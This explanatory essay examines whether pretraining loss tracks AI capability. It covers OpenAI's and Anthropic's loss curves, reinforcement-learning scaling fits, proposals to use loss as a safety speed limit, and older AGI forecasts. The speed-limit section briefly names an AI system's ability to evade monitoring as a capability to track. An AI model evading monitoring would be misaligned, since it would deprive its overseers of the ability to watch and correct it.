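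Pretraining loss also does not capture the benefit of reasoning at run time. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and each token it writes gives it another pass through the network. In a loss calculation, the model has to predict each next token from the preceding text without first writing out any steps. If the next line of a program depends on a page of working, the loss does not reflect the model's ability to do that working. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), one point in Pachocki's post is that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

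Repeated attempts can raise scores without further training. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one right answer in 100 independent attempts. If software can recognise the right answer, the system's success rate rises from 2% to 87% while the loss stays the same.

Epoch AI's *have ai capabilities accelerated* finds that capabilities began rising faster when reasoning models arrived, but cautions that developers used more reinforcement learning, used more compute to run the models, and had them produce reasoning tokens all within the same few months. Three of Epoch AI's four metrics sped up, while the fourth, based on a programming test called WeirdML V2, followed a single linear trend. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has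 not focused on these conditions. The result is consistent with much of the gain coming from more attempts, tools and tokens, but one test is weak evidence.

Pachocki does not dispute that other methods matter, but he says they mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of text. Raschka similarly says that pretraining supplies the knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the software around the model lets the model apply it. If this is right, pretraining loss measures how much intelligence there is to harness, and a forecaster needs a separate measure of how much of it a given system uses.

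### OpenAI's curve

Pachocki's curve covers 13 base models, all of which OpenAI measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. Staff were using this measure well before they published it. *GPT 4.5*, a web page of annotated quotations from OpenAI employees, records them calling the internal codebase their best held-out data because they know it isn't on the internet. It also records them joking that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

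Pachocki linked some of the levels to capabilities. The table's middle column converts each loss into the probability the model typically gave the right token.

| Loss (nats per token) | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| About 0.76 | 47% | First groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | "Further transformative capabilities", expected |

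All the progress from GPT-3.5 to a model that does original mathematics corresponds to a rise from 37% to 47%. Small differences in loss can clearly matter, which counts against the argument that a model near its floor has little left to gain. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how near the floor these models are, because the company has published no irreducible term for its code.

The last row is a forecast, and the curve gives it little support. Pachocki matched levels to capabilities after the models existed. In thezvi (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on the post, AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarks that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which levels. The model at 0.76 had also been through far more reinforcement learning than GPT-4, so its mathematical results can't be credited to the drop in loss alone. Something important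 may well happen between 0.68 and 0.70, but the reason to think so is that AI has been improving quickly in general, not anything about those two numbers.

The commentary also notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, and that the steady decline began only with GPT-5.3. Over those three years, OpenAI's models went from answering questions to working through hard problems in mathematics and programming. From this, thezvi concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply a larger model.

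### GPT-4o and o3

In his reply of 4 December, Kaplan cited this flat stretch as a reason not to rely on loss. He published Anthropic's curve beside OpenAI's and argued that large-scale reinforcement learning had produced big gains in capability with almost no change in loss. He measured capability mainly with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report that labels the scores AECI, apparently Anthropic's version of the index.

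| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their pretraining losses differ by only 0.002 nats. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, discusses the same two models and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning should not be credited with all 22 points, because o3 also uses far more tokens per answer, and the two changes came together.

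GPT-4.5 is harder to reconcile with the view that loss equals intelligence. Its loss is clearly the lowest in the table, yet it scores 12 points below o3. It does score 10 points above GPT-4o, the only other model in the table that isn't a reasoning model, so lower loss did bring higher scores between models that used their pretraining in roughly the same way. If that pair is representative, reducing loss by 0.028 nats adds 10 points, and the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 would have needed a reduction of about 0.06 nats, or nearly three years of pretraining progress at the rate OpenAI's loss was falling before 2026. A rate based on two models is only illustrative, but it gives an idea of how much a forecaster would have missed by watching the loss alone.

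Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

These gains reached different companies at different times, which helps to identify their cause. In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist separates the ECI record by developer. The best score across the industry began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, and nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores showed nothing similar in 2024, but their growth sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. Many people attribute the later change to coding agents that help with AI research. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning could explain it instead, having reached Anthropic a year or so after OpenAI. Nobody had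 attributed the 2024 acceleration to coding agents, because the agents available then weren't good enough. The Anthropic data are sparse and noisy, as nostalgebraist admits, and the timing alone can't rule out that both causes contributed in 2025.

The forum post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, written when Grok 4 and GPT-5 were the newest models, suggests that such gains are a one-time effect. Reinforcement learning began with a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining, so developers could scale it up much faster than their total budgets. Once the two use about the same amount, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as everything else. The post estimates that, if the acceleration stopped soon, it would have brought the long-term trend in METR's time horizons (the length of tasks that models can complete) forward by less than a year. The reasoning is sound, but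 the estimate now looks low. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's ECI scores kept rising at the faster rate for the whole period after 2024. Two years at double speed adds two extra years of progress at the old rate, though ECI and time horizons are different measures and other improvements may have sustained the faster pace.

### Ceilings in reinforcement-learning curves

Since loss misses these gains, researchers have begun to fit curves to reinforcement learning itself. The formulas come with a new constant that is as easy to misread as E. In 2025, Devvrit Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of GPU time on a systematic study. They tracked the share of held-out problems that a model solves, R, as a function of the compute C spent on reinforcement learning, and fitted

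R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the rate that the curve approaches as compute goes to infinity. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve is S-shaped instead of a power law because a success rate can't go above 100%. Fits to the early part of a run predicted the rest well, including for one run of 100,000 GPU-hours.

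A is the ceiling for one base model, one training recipe and one set of problems, though a forecaster could easily take it for the most that reinforcement learning can achieve. Many of the choices that Khatri and colleagues tested changed mainly how fast a model approached its ceiling, but some changed the ceiling itself. Doing one calculation in the model's output layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted A from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers slowed learning at first but led to a higher ceiling, and a larger base model also had a higher ceiling. A company that improves its pretraining, or lets its models think for longer, therefore moves to a curve with a different A.

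The fit also has the weakness described earlier for E, because a curve that approaches a low ceiling quickly can look like one that approaches a high ceiling slowly. In the invented example below, both curves start at 20%. Curve P has A = 60%, B = 1 and C_mid = 4. Curve Q has A = 70%, B = 0.845 and C_mid = 7.11.

| Compute | Success rate on curve P | Success rate on curve Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% | 28.0% |
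| 4 | 40.0% | 39.0% |
| 10 (end of the run) | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| 100 | 58.5% | 65.2% |
| 1,000 | 59.8% | 69.2% |
| No limit | 60% | 70% |

From 1 to 10 units of compute, the curves differ by at most one percentage point, which is about the smallest difference a test of a thousand problems can detect. A developer can use either curve to predict the run's performance after twice the compute. Quoting 60% as the method's limit, however, means choosing between the curves without evidence. A run that has visibly flattened gives a much better estimate of A, but only for the recipe used in that run.

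### The break in early 2026

OpenAI's loss fell slowly while reasoning was driving capability, then began falling faster. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the published points and estimated the breakpoint from the data. Loss fell by 0.022 nats a year before the break in February 2026 and by 0.156 nats a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left out OpenAI's unreleased internal model, so the result doesn't depend on the most extreme point. The slope of the steeper line is uncertain because it rests on a few models released within about nine months. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times faster, depending on how one fits the trend.

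Anyone who uses Pachocki's levels as a timetable will get very different dates depending on the slope they choose. A developer at 0.76 would reach the window from 0.70 to 0.68 in about five to six months at the new rate, but in roughly three to four years at the old rate.

Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead, because each multiplication of compute removes fewer nats than the one before. In the Hoffmann formula, with the budget split in the best way, the speed at which loss falls is

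κ × reducible loss × growth rate of ln(effective compute)

where κ is the compute exponent and effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. The reducible loss only gets smaller. For loss to fall 7.1 times faster, the growth rate of the logarithm must therefore rise by at least that much. If the effective compute behind OpenAI's base models had been growing 1.5-fold a year, it would now have to grow 18-fold. If it had been growing fourfold, it would have to grow about 19,000-fold, which nobody could believe. Either OpenAI's base models gained very little effective compute before 2026, or the new ones follow a curve with different constants.

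In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation based mainly on the first possibility. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model code-named Spud followed in about March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 Astra came roughly five or six months later, which was enough time for another of the largest training runs, since outsiders think these take three to four months. Having solved its problems, the company could apply two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused computing power in quick succession. gw doesn't insist that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, and faults METR for leaving it out.

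The long flat stretch supports this account, and so does a comparison with Anthropic. Techkoll reports that in METR's updated analysis, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR says part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. The ratio of seven may therefore be due partly to OpenAI's slow decline before 2026.

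The flat stretch may also partly reflect which models OpenAI chose to sell. OpenAI had a base model at 0.876 when it released GPT-4.5, but the later GPT-5.2 was back near GPT-4's level. A large base model is expensive to run, and reasoning multiplies the number of tokens it has to produce, so a company might sensibly prefer a smaller base model with a higher loss. If OpenAI did so, the curve would understate how well its models could already predict text in 2025, and the drop in 2026 would partly reflect a decision to use bigger or more expensive base models.

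Recovery at OpenAI cannot explain the hint of acceleration at Anthropic. The explanation that has alarmed people most is that AI is now speeding up AI research. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the pace of such research at Anthropic had doubled by October, probably because the company was using AI to automate the work. METR's range was from 30% faster to three times as fast. Anthropic did not let METR examine how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety research, or publish the company's assessment of its progress on fundamental algorithms. That assessment would have been the most relevant evidence for pretraining.

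Even the top of that range is too small to explain OpenAI's break. If the pace of research at OpenAI had also tripled and loss had fallen in proportion, a decline of 0.022 a year would have become 0.066, less than half of 0.156. AI assistance may well have contributed, and it could have helped OpenAI fix its pretraining. But Pachocki describes an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, as a future possibility, conceivable as soon as 2027.

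OpenAI keeps its training budgets secret, so it is hard to judge how much of the fall came from compute. For Anthropic, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. That limit is about 170 times Chinchilla's budget, so Anthropic's progress this year can't have come from enormous runs alone. Much of it must have come from better algorithms and data, whether people or AI systems found them.

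The fall could also be partly an artefact of measurement. Toby Ord has raised this worry about the shape of OpenAI's curve, and thezvi, who doubts it, notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. A small sample is less of a problem than it sounds, because every model predicts the same tokens, so an unusually hard passage raises all their losses together.

A more specific concern, which thezvi passes on, is that the chart may not correct for a change of tokeniser. OpenAI switched from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to one of about 200,000 for GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If the new one produced 5% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.86 on the old scale would appear as 0.905. An uncorrected switch could have hidden real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and made the early part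 of the curve too flat, but it would not explain a steep drop two years later.

The training mixture is harder to rule out. A developer that trains on more code, or on code more like its own, will lower its model's loss on code without improving the model's predictions of other text. Raschka expects some of the gains in pretraining to come from decisions such as how much code to include. The companies have also been competing hardest on coding. A second curve, measured on ordinary prose, would show how much of the 2026 fall in loss is general.

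The evidence suggests that OpenAI's ratio is so large mainly because the company was recovering from a weak period. It also points to a smaller acceleration that Anthropic seems to share, and AI-assisted research is a plausible cause of that acceleration. Attributing the whole factor of seven to AI improving itself ignores the other possible causes.

### Why the capability indices show no break

If loss tracked capability closely, ECI should have turned upwards when loss turned downwards. According to Techkoll, METR finds no such break in ECI or in its own index, the MCI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and colleagues at METR, explains how they calculate the MCI. On 5 December, Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a possible explanation for the lack of a break in a research note, a format that METR reviews less thoroughly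 than its reports.

One proposal is that benchmark scores depend on how well the base model predicts text, which pretraining loss measures, and how effectively the finished model uses additional output tokens. OpenAI's progress has shifted between the two. From GPT-4o to o3, the models became much better at using tokens while the loss stayed flat, and in 2026 the loss fell quickly. Neither index limits how many tokens a model can use, so both record the combined effect, which can rise steadily even when only one component is improving at a time.

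This hypothesis fits the comparison of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3, where each component seems to have raised the score separately. It also makes a testable prediction that on benchmarks that forbid reasoning and allow only a short answer, OpenAI's models should have improved slowly until early 2026 and then faster. WeirdML V2 offers a partial test, and its scores did not accelerate in 2024, as the hypothesis would predict. The hypothesis's main weakness is that it requires a coincidence, in which gains from using tokens slowed at about the time that gains from pretraining picked up, and by a similar amount.

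A more sceptical answer is that ECI and loss were never comparable scales. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares ECI to IQ, where the size of a point depends on modelling assumptions, and loss to reaction time, which is related to intelligence, but not linearly. If someone's chance of outscoring you on a mathematics test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, they haven't necessarily gained the same amount of mathematical ability each time. The post adds that the 2024 acceleration in both ECI and METR's time horizons might come from a flaw the two measures share, in which case neither confirms the other.

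This is a good reason to distrust comparisons of slopes, including the claim that progress "doubled" in 2024, but it applies less well to a sudden break. If ECI were a smooth function of loss, a sharp bend in one would produce a bend in the other, unless the function's slope happened to fall about sevenfold at just the loss that OpenAI reached in February 2026. However, there are too few models to tell a sharp bend from a gradual curve, and a change in ECI may take more time to appear.

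Loss and capability are still partly related. 机器之心 describes three unreleased models at the end of Anthropic's curve, from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a capability score well above that of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

### Loss as a speed limit

Pachocki published OpenAI's curve to propose that developers use it to control their pace. Each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. Kaplan welcomed the openness but described three drawbacks of basing limits on loss, all of which follow from what loss measures.

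The most serious problem with a limit on pretraining loss is that the loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.90 on OpenAI's scale would have permitted o3, at 0.902, and prohibited GPT-4.5, which scores 12 points lower. Developers near such a limit would also have a reason to shift effort to reinforcement learning. According to oaoage's summary, Kaplan thinks this route could be more dangerous. Lorica mentions a related problem, that companies could spend the waiting period finding better training methods and then cross the line much faster once it moved.

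Developers can also change the measured loss without changing what a model can do. oaoage gives the composition of the training data and the format of the evaluation as examples. If a safety limit is based on loss, developers are tempted to make loss look high. A company could leave some of its code out of pretraining and add it in a later stage, after the measurement, or adopt a tokeniser with longer tokens. Reporting loss per byte would correct for the tokeniser but not for the missing code.

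There is also no common scale yet on which to write a common limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. A loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's code does not correspond to any particular value on Anthropic's. A shared test set would solve this if every company could be measured on it and none could train on it. For now, thezvi would settle for each developer publishing its own series, because the path of loss within one family of models is informative even if the levels are not.

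Loss still has an advantage over compute, the quantity governments have mostly used for thresholds, because it falls whether a company buys more chips or finds a better algorithm. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, points out that much of the current acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A compute threshold misses such gains, and McCandlish's remark about models below 10²⁶ operations suggests how much it can miss. A developer can also measure loss when pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning has produced a system that anyone could misuse. A limit on loss doesn't depend on E, since it only compares a measured loss with a chosen number.

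That number is hard to choose because nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which loss. Anthropic proposes tracking general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research together. A ceiling on pretraining could be part of such a scheme. On its own, it would limit how much a base model has learned to predict, but developers could still improve how well the finished system uses what the base model has learned.

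## Forecasts that turned the formula into dates or ceilings

OpenAI's loss levels are a recent example of an old method. Several well-known forecasts use a scaling law to calculate the compute needed to reach a target that would mark some momentous kind of AI, then convert that compute into a date by assuming how fast computing power will grow. Because the exponents are small, a slight change in the target or the constants greatly changes the compute estimate.

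### Gwern's extrapolation from GPT-3

In 2020, soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, estimated how much compute a model would need to predict web text as well as a person. OpenAI's curve for the GPT-3 models was

L = 2.57 × C^−0.048

with C in petaflop-days. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop-days, which gives a loss of 1.73. Gwern guessed that a person would have about half that loss, or 0.86, and found that a model would need 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute to match it.

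Gwern gave two dates. If the compute used by the largest AI projects kept doubling every 3.4 months, a developer could train such a model in 2027. If developers instead waited for costs to fall, and the price of a given result halved every 16 months, a run that would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020 would cost about $1 billion in 2038.

All of this was in a footnote, where Gwern called the extrapolation irresponsible and said such results were a good reason to expect the compute trend to break. The essay also said that nobody, including its author, knew which abilities would come with a lower loss. In later forum discussions, people called the essay's figure for human performance, 0.7 bits per character, "the human baseline", though Shannon's estimate, which the essay quotes, was a range of 0.6 to 1.3.

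The human target was the weakest part of the calculation. Gwern had no human score for GPT-3's test text and inferred the factor of two from other tests. One of the human scores on those tests was heavily extrapolated, and OpenAI had given another without a source. These scores were perplexities, but Gwern halved the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Halving GPT-3's perplexity would mean a loss of 1.04, which takes only about 42,000 times its compute. Shlegeris and colleagues later found that people are worse than GPT-2-large at predicting tokens, so GPT-3 had probably passed the human level before Gwern wrote.

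The curve was also unreliable when extrapolated that far. It has no term for irreducible loss, and an irreducible loss above 0.86, about half of Hoffmann and colleagues' E, would make Gwern's target unreachable. The target needs about 800,000 times the compute at which Kaplan and colleagues had said one of their own laws must fail.

A mix-up of units made the predicted gain from further scaling look smaller than it was. Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so GPT-3 had cut it by about a quarter. On Gwern's curve, another thousandfold increase in compute would lower the loss by 0.49 nats, nearly as much as the 0.57-nat drop from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

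The 3.4-month doubling did not last. Epoch AI reported in 2022 that OpenAI's estimate had been too aggressive and that the trend may already have been breaking when OpenAI published it. AI now does original mathematics, which can make the 2027 date look prescient, but developers used a different method from the one forecast. McCandlish puts most of the 2026 Claude models at less than 10²⁶ operations, which is less than about 320 times GPT-3's compute, and those models also had extensive reinforcement learning.

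### The exponent in the biological anchors report

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, started from the human brain instead of a target loss. Ajeya Cotra, who later co-wrote METR's analysis of OpenAI's loss curve, was then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. She asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. For most of her scenarios, the training compute was

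F × H × K P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, and K P^α is the number of data points needed to train them. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of data it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse.

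Cotra put F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and P at about 3 × 10¹⁴. Her central value for the exponent α was about 0.8, with a wide spread that included 1. She combined this calculation with other ways of counting the compute that produced human intelligence. Epoch AI's summary gives these medians and weights:

| Anchor | Median compute (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
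| One human lifetime of learning | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The neural network and genome anchors, which carry 75% of the weight, all use α. The final forecast gave transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving before 2030 and a 47% chance before 2050, with a median of 2052.

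Chinchilla seemed to undermine this forecast in 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues found that data should grow in proportion to model size, which means an α of 1. The model in Cotra's forecast is about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3. If the data requirement at GPT-3's size stays the same, raising α from 0.8 to 1 multiplies the compute by 1,700^0.2, or about 4.4. Cotra's 0.8 was already much closer to 1 than the 0.37 implied by Kaplan and colleagues' advice on splitting a compute budget.

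The correction moved Cotra's forecast later, even though Chinchilla showed developers how to reach any given loss with less compute, which should bring advanced AI closer. Her calculation fixes the size of the model in advance, so a finding that each parameter needs more data increases the compute needed to train it. The calculation doesn't account for the better model that the extra data would produce.

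Most people remembered the number 2050 from Cotra's document, which she called a work in progress and asked people not to share in simplified form, for example by posting only its key charts. She named the horizon length, which ranges from one second to about 30 years, as her largest uncertainty. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, described the framework in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* as a tool for informing estimates of when AI would arrive.

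*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, judges that date about 20 years too late and mainly blames the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make compute about 30% more effective each year. She based this largely on one study of image recognition and said she had done very little research on the subject. Epoch AI later put the figure at about 200%. With hardware and spending included, Cotra forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, while the measured growth was 10.7-fold.

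By a rough calculation, the growth rate matters much more than the exponent. The medium-horizon anchor needs about 10¹¹ times GPT-3's compute. That takes about 20 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 11 at 10.7-fold, which moves the date from 2040 to 2031. (Cotra's own dates are later because she also capped spending and algorithmic progress.) Correcting α adds only a little over a year at the slower rate. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's measurements into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model and got 2030 instead of 2043.

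Astral Codex Ten concludes that the method was largely right and one input was wrong. That is fair as a comparison of growth rates, but a revised date near 2030 is still a forecast and does not confirm the anchors. Faster algorithmic progress also does not answer Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier objection that nobody knew how the brain's computation related to what an AI would need.

### The Direct Approach, from loss to pages of text

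In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed a way to infer a model's abilities from its loss without comparing models to brains. They argued that if an expert can't tell a model's scientific papers from real ones, the model must be at least as competent as the people who wrote the real ones. They called this method the Direct Approach and used the Hoffmann formula to estimate how much training a model would need to reach that point.

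Imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and must decide whether a person or a model wrote it. The judge starts undecided and stops at 90% confidence, when the odds are 9 to 1. The natural logarithm of 9 is 2.20. An ideal judge is right nine times in ten, so the average net evidence needed is

0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats

Each token supplies, on average, as much evidence as the KL divergence, which is the reducible loss if E is the entropy of the text. Real judges miss most of the clues, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the length by a slowdown factor s:

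tokens needed ≈ 1.76 s / (L − E)

In an internal poll, Epoch AI staff gave a median guess of 53 for s. At Chinchilla's budget, the published constants give a reducible loss of about 0.24 nats, so an ideal judge would need 7 tokens and, at s = 53, a human expert would need about 390. Liu's *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* notes that halving the reducible loss doubles the time the judge needs. Halving it also takes 91 times the compute with the published constants, or 49 times with the refitted ones.

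Epoch AI's staff also guessed how long the judge would have to stay fooled before the model counted as transformative. Their 80% range was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a midpoint of about 21,000 on a log scale. An average scientific paper is about 5,600 tokens. The table applies the formula with s = 53 and the best split between model size and data.

| Text needed to detect the model (tokens) | Target reducible loss | Compute, published constants | Compute, refitted constants | Reduction |
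|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.047 | 2.5 × 10²⁸ | 5.2 × 10²⁶ | 48-fold |
| 5,600 | 0.017 | 2.1 × 10³¹ | 1.7 × 10²⁹ | 120-fold |
| 21,000 | 0.0044 | 1.1 × 10³⁵ | 2.8 × 10³² | 400-fold |
| 222,000 | 0.00042 | 5.3 × 10⁴¹ | 1.6 × 10³⁸ | 3,400-fold |

The two sets of constants describe the same training runs, but the answer in the middle row differs between them by a factor of 400. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, that difference amounts to about two and a half years. A year later, Besiroglu himself led the team that found the faults in the published constants.

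Uncertainty about the slowdown factor matters even more. In the poll, its 15th percentile was about 10 and its 85th was 290. With the published constants, going from the lower value to the higher multiplies the compute by nearly four billion. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring the factor by having volunteers reveal a text word by word and signal when they were 90% sure of its origin.

However, better measurements of people would not reduce the uncertainty in E. The target in the middle row requires a model within 0.0044 nats of the floor, but the standard error of E in the refit is 0.03 nats, about seven times as large. If the fitted E includes even 0.005 nats of patterns that models of this type never learn, an ideal judge could use those patterns, and no amount of compute would be enough to reach the target.

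Loss measures how badly a model predicts human text, but the judge may be reading text the model wrote. The KL divergence is not the same in both directions, and the scaling law gives only one. A model can therefore have a low loss and still be easy for the judge to identify, because it sometimes writes things no person would.

The online version of Epoch AI's model allowed for uncertainty in the scaling law by drawing the constants from probability distributions, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for each exponent and 25 for A and B. But it varied B and β separately, although their fitted values rise and fall together. The refitted β of 0.366 is within two standard deviations of the published value, but the refitted B of 2,085 is 67 standard deviations away. Pairing the new β with the old B would put Chinchilla's data term at 0.015 nats instead of 0.075. The page also lists A as 306 instead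 of 406, which would cut the compute by more than half.

Barnett and Besiroglu called their result a highly speculative, soft upper bound, because a model might do excellent research without writing like a person, just as chess programs play superhuman chess without playing like people. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, a post explaining the approach, adds that the approach does not predict that developers will train models to copy people exactly. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, still wanted the paper to state more plainly that it offered a conditional forecast of an upper bound.

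The caveats became harder to see once the bound was turned into a date. To get a central estimate, Epoch AI moved the whole distribution of compute requirements towards 10²⁵ operations, reducing each value's distance from that point on a logarithmic scale to five-sevenths of the original. For the middle row with the published constants, this cuts the requirement from 10³⁵ to about 10³², a larger change than the refit made. Combined with assumptions about spending, chips and algorithms, the model gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI and a 57% chance of it by 2030. Epoch AI warned that these figures were not its authors' overall views. The method concerns only whether a judge can detect the model, but some readers thought it was about matching human skill at predicting tokens, as Gwern's calculation is.

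Later progress is consistent with an upper bound, since models began doing original research with far less than 10³² operations. This only weakly supports the calculation, because a bound millions of times too high would also be consistent with that progress. The method also leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, because they do not make a model's writing harder to tell from a person's.

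Justifying the word "bound" also takes more than a correct formula. A convincing paper can report an experiment that never took place, and a judge who sees only the text may be unable to tell. A model could therefore write papers that are indistinguishable from a scientist's even if it couldn't run a laboratory.

### The scaling wall of November 2024

News reports in November 2024 suggested that the curve these forecasts extended for decades was already failing. On 9 November, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Some employees said it was not reliably better at tasks such as coding. The report also mentioned a shortage of high-quality training text and the high cost of running the model.

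Two days later, Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, as saying that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He called the 2010s the age of scaling and said researchers were now looking for the next thing. The article also described delays and disappointing results at several laboratories, and their growing interest in letting models reason for longer. On 13 November, Bloomberg reported that Orion had missed OpenAI's internal expectations, that Google's next Gemini was also falling short, and that Anthropic's largest new model had improved less than its size and cost seemed to justify.

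Altman replied on 14 November that "there is no wall". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview that week that scaling would probably continue, although nobody had explained in theory why it worked. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that pretraining was still scaling but called the scaling law an empirical observation rather than a law of physics. In December, Sutskever told a research conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computing power was growing while the supply of internet text was not.

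These statements can all be true, because "scaling has hit a wall" could mean at least three things: that loss had stopped following its predicted curve, that loss was on the curve but the products disappointed people, or that reaching the next point on the curve cost more than it was worth. Much of the coverage moved between these claims without identifying which one the evidence supported.

None of the three reports included a loss figure, so they could not show that a scaling law had failed. A model that matched its forecast loss exactly might still have seemed disappointing. Outsiders estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Using ten times that compute would lower the total loss by about 0.04 nats with the published Hoffmann constants and 0.03 with the refitted ones, or roughly 2%, and the formula doesn't predict whether customers would notice the difference.

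OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Its loss was slightly below GPT-4o's, so pretraining was still lowering the loss. People outside OpenAI don't know the training compute, so they can't check whether the loss fell as far as the company's scaling law predicted. The claim that loss stopped following the scaling law remains unproven for OpenAI, and the reports gave no evidence of it at Google or Anthropic.

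The evidence for disappointing products is much stronger. OpenAI's reasoning models soon beat GPT-4.5, and the company withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API within months. Capability scores help explain the mood in 2024. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, less than four points in 15 months.

However, the slow period was already over when the reports appeared. OpenAI had released o1-mini in September 2024, and it scored 136.6. The best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. People who concluded from the Orion story that AI as a whole was slowing down were wrong, because the story was about only one way of improving it.

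The claim about cost was partly right in 2024, when reinforcement learning and longer reasoning were much cheaper ways to raise scores. But the high cost of one large model does not show that pretraining has stopped producing worthwhile gains, and the steep fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 is strong evidence against a permanent halt.

### The trend lines that replaced loss

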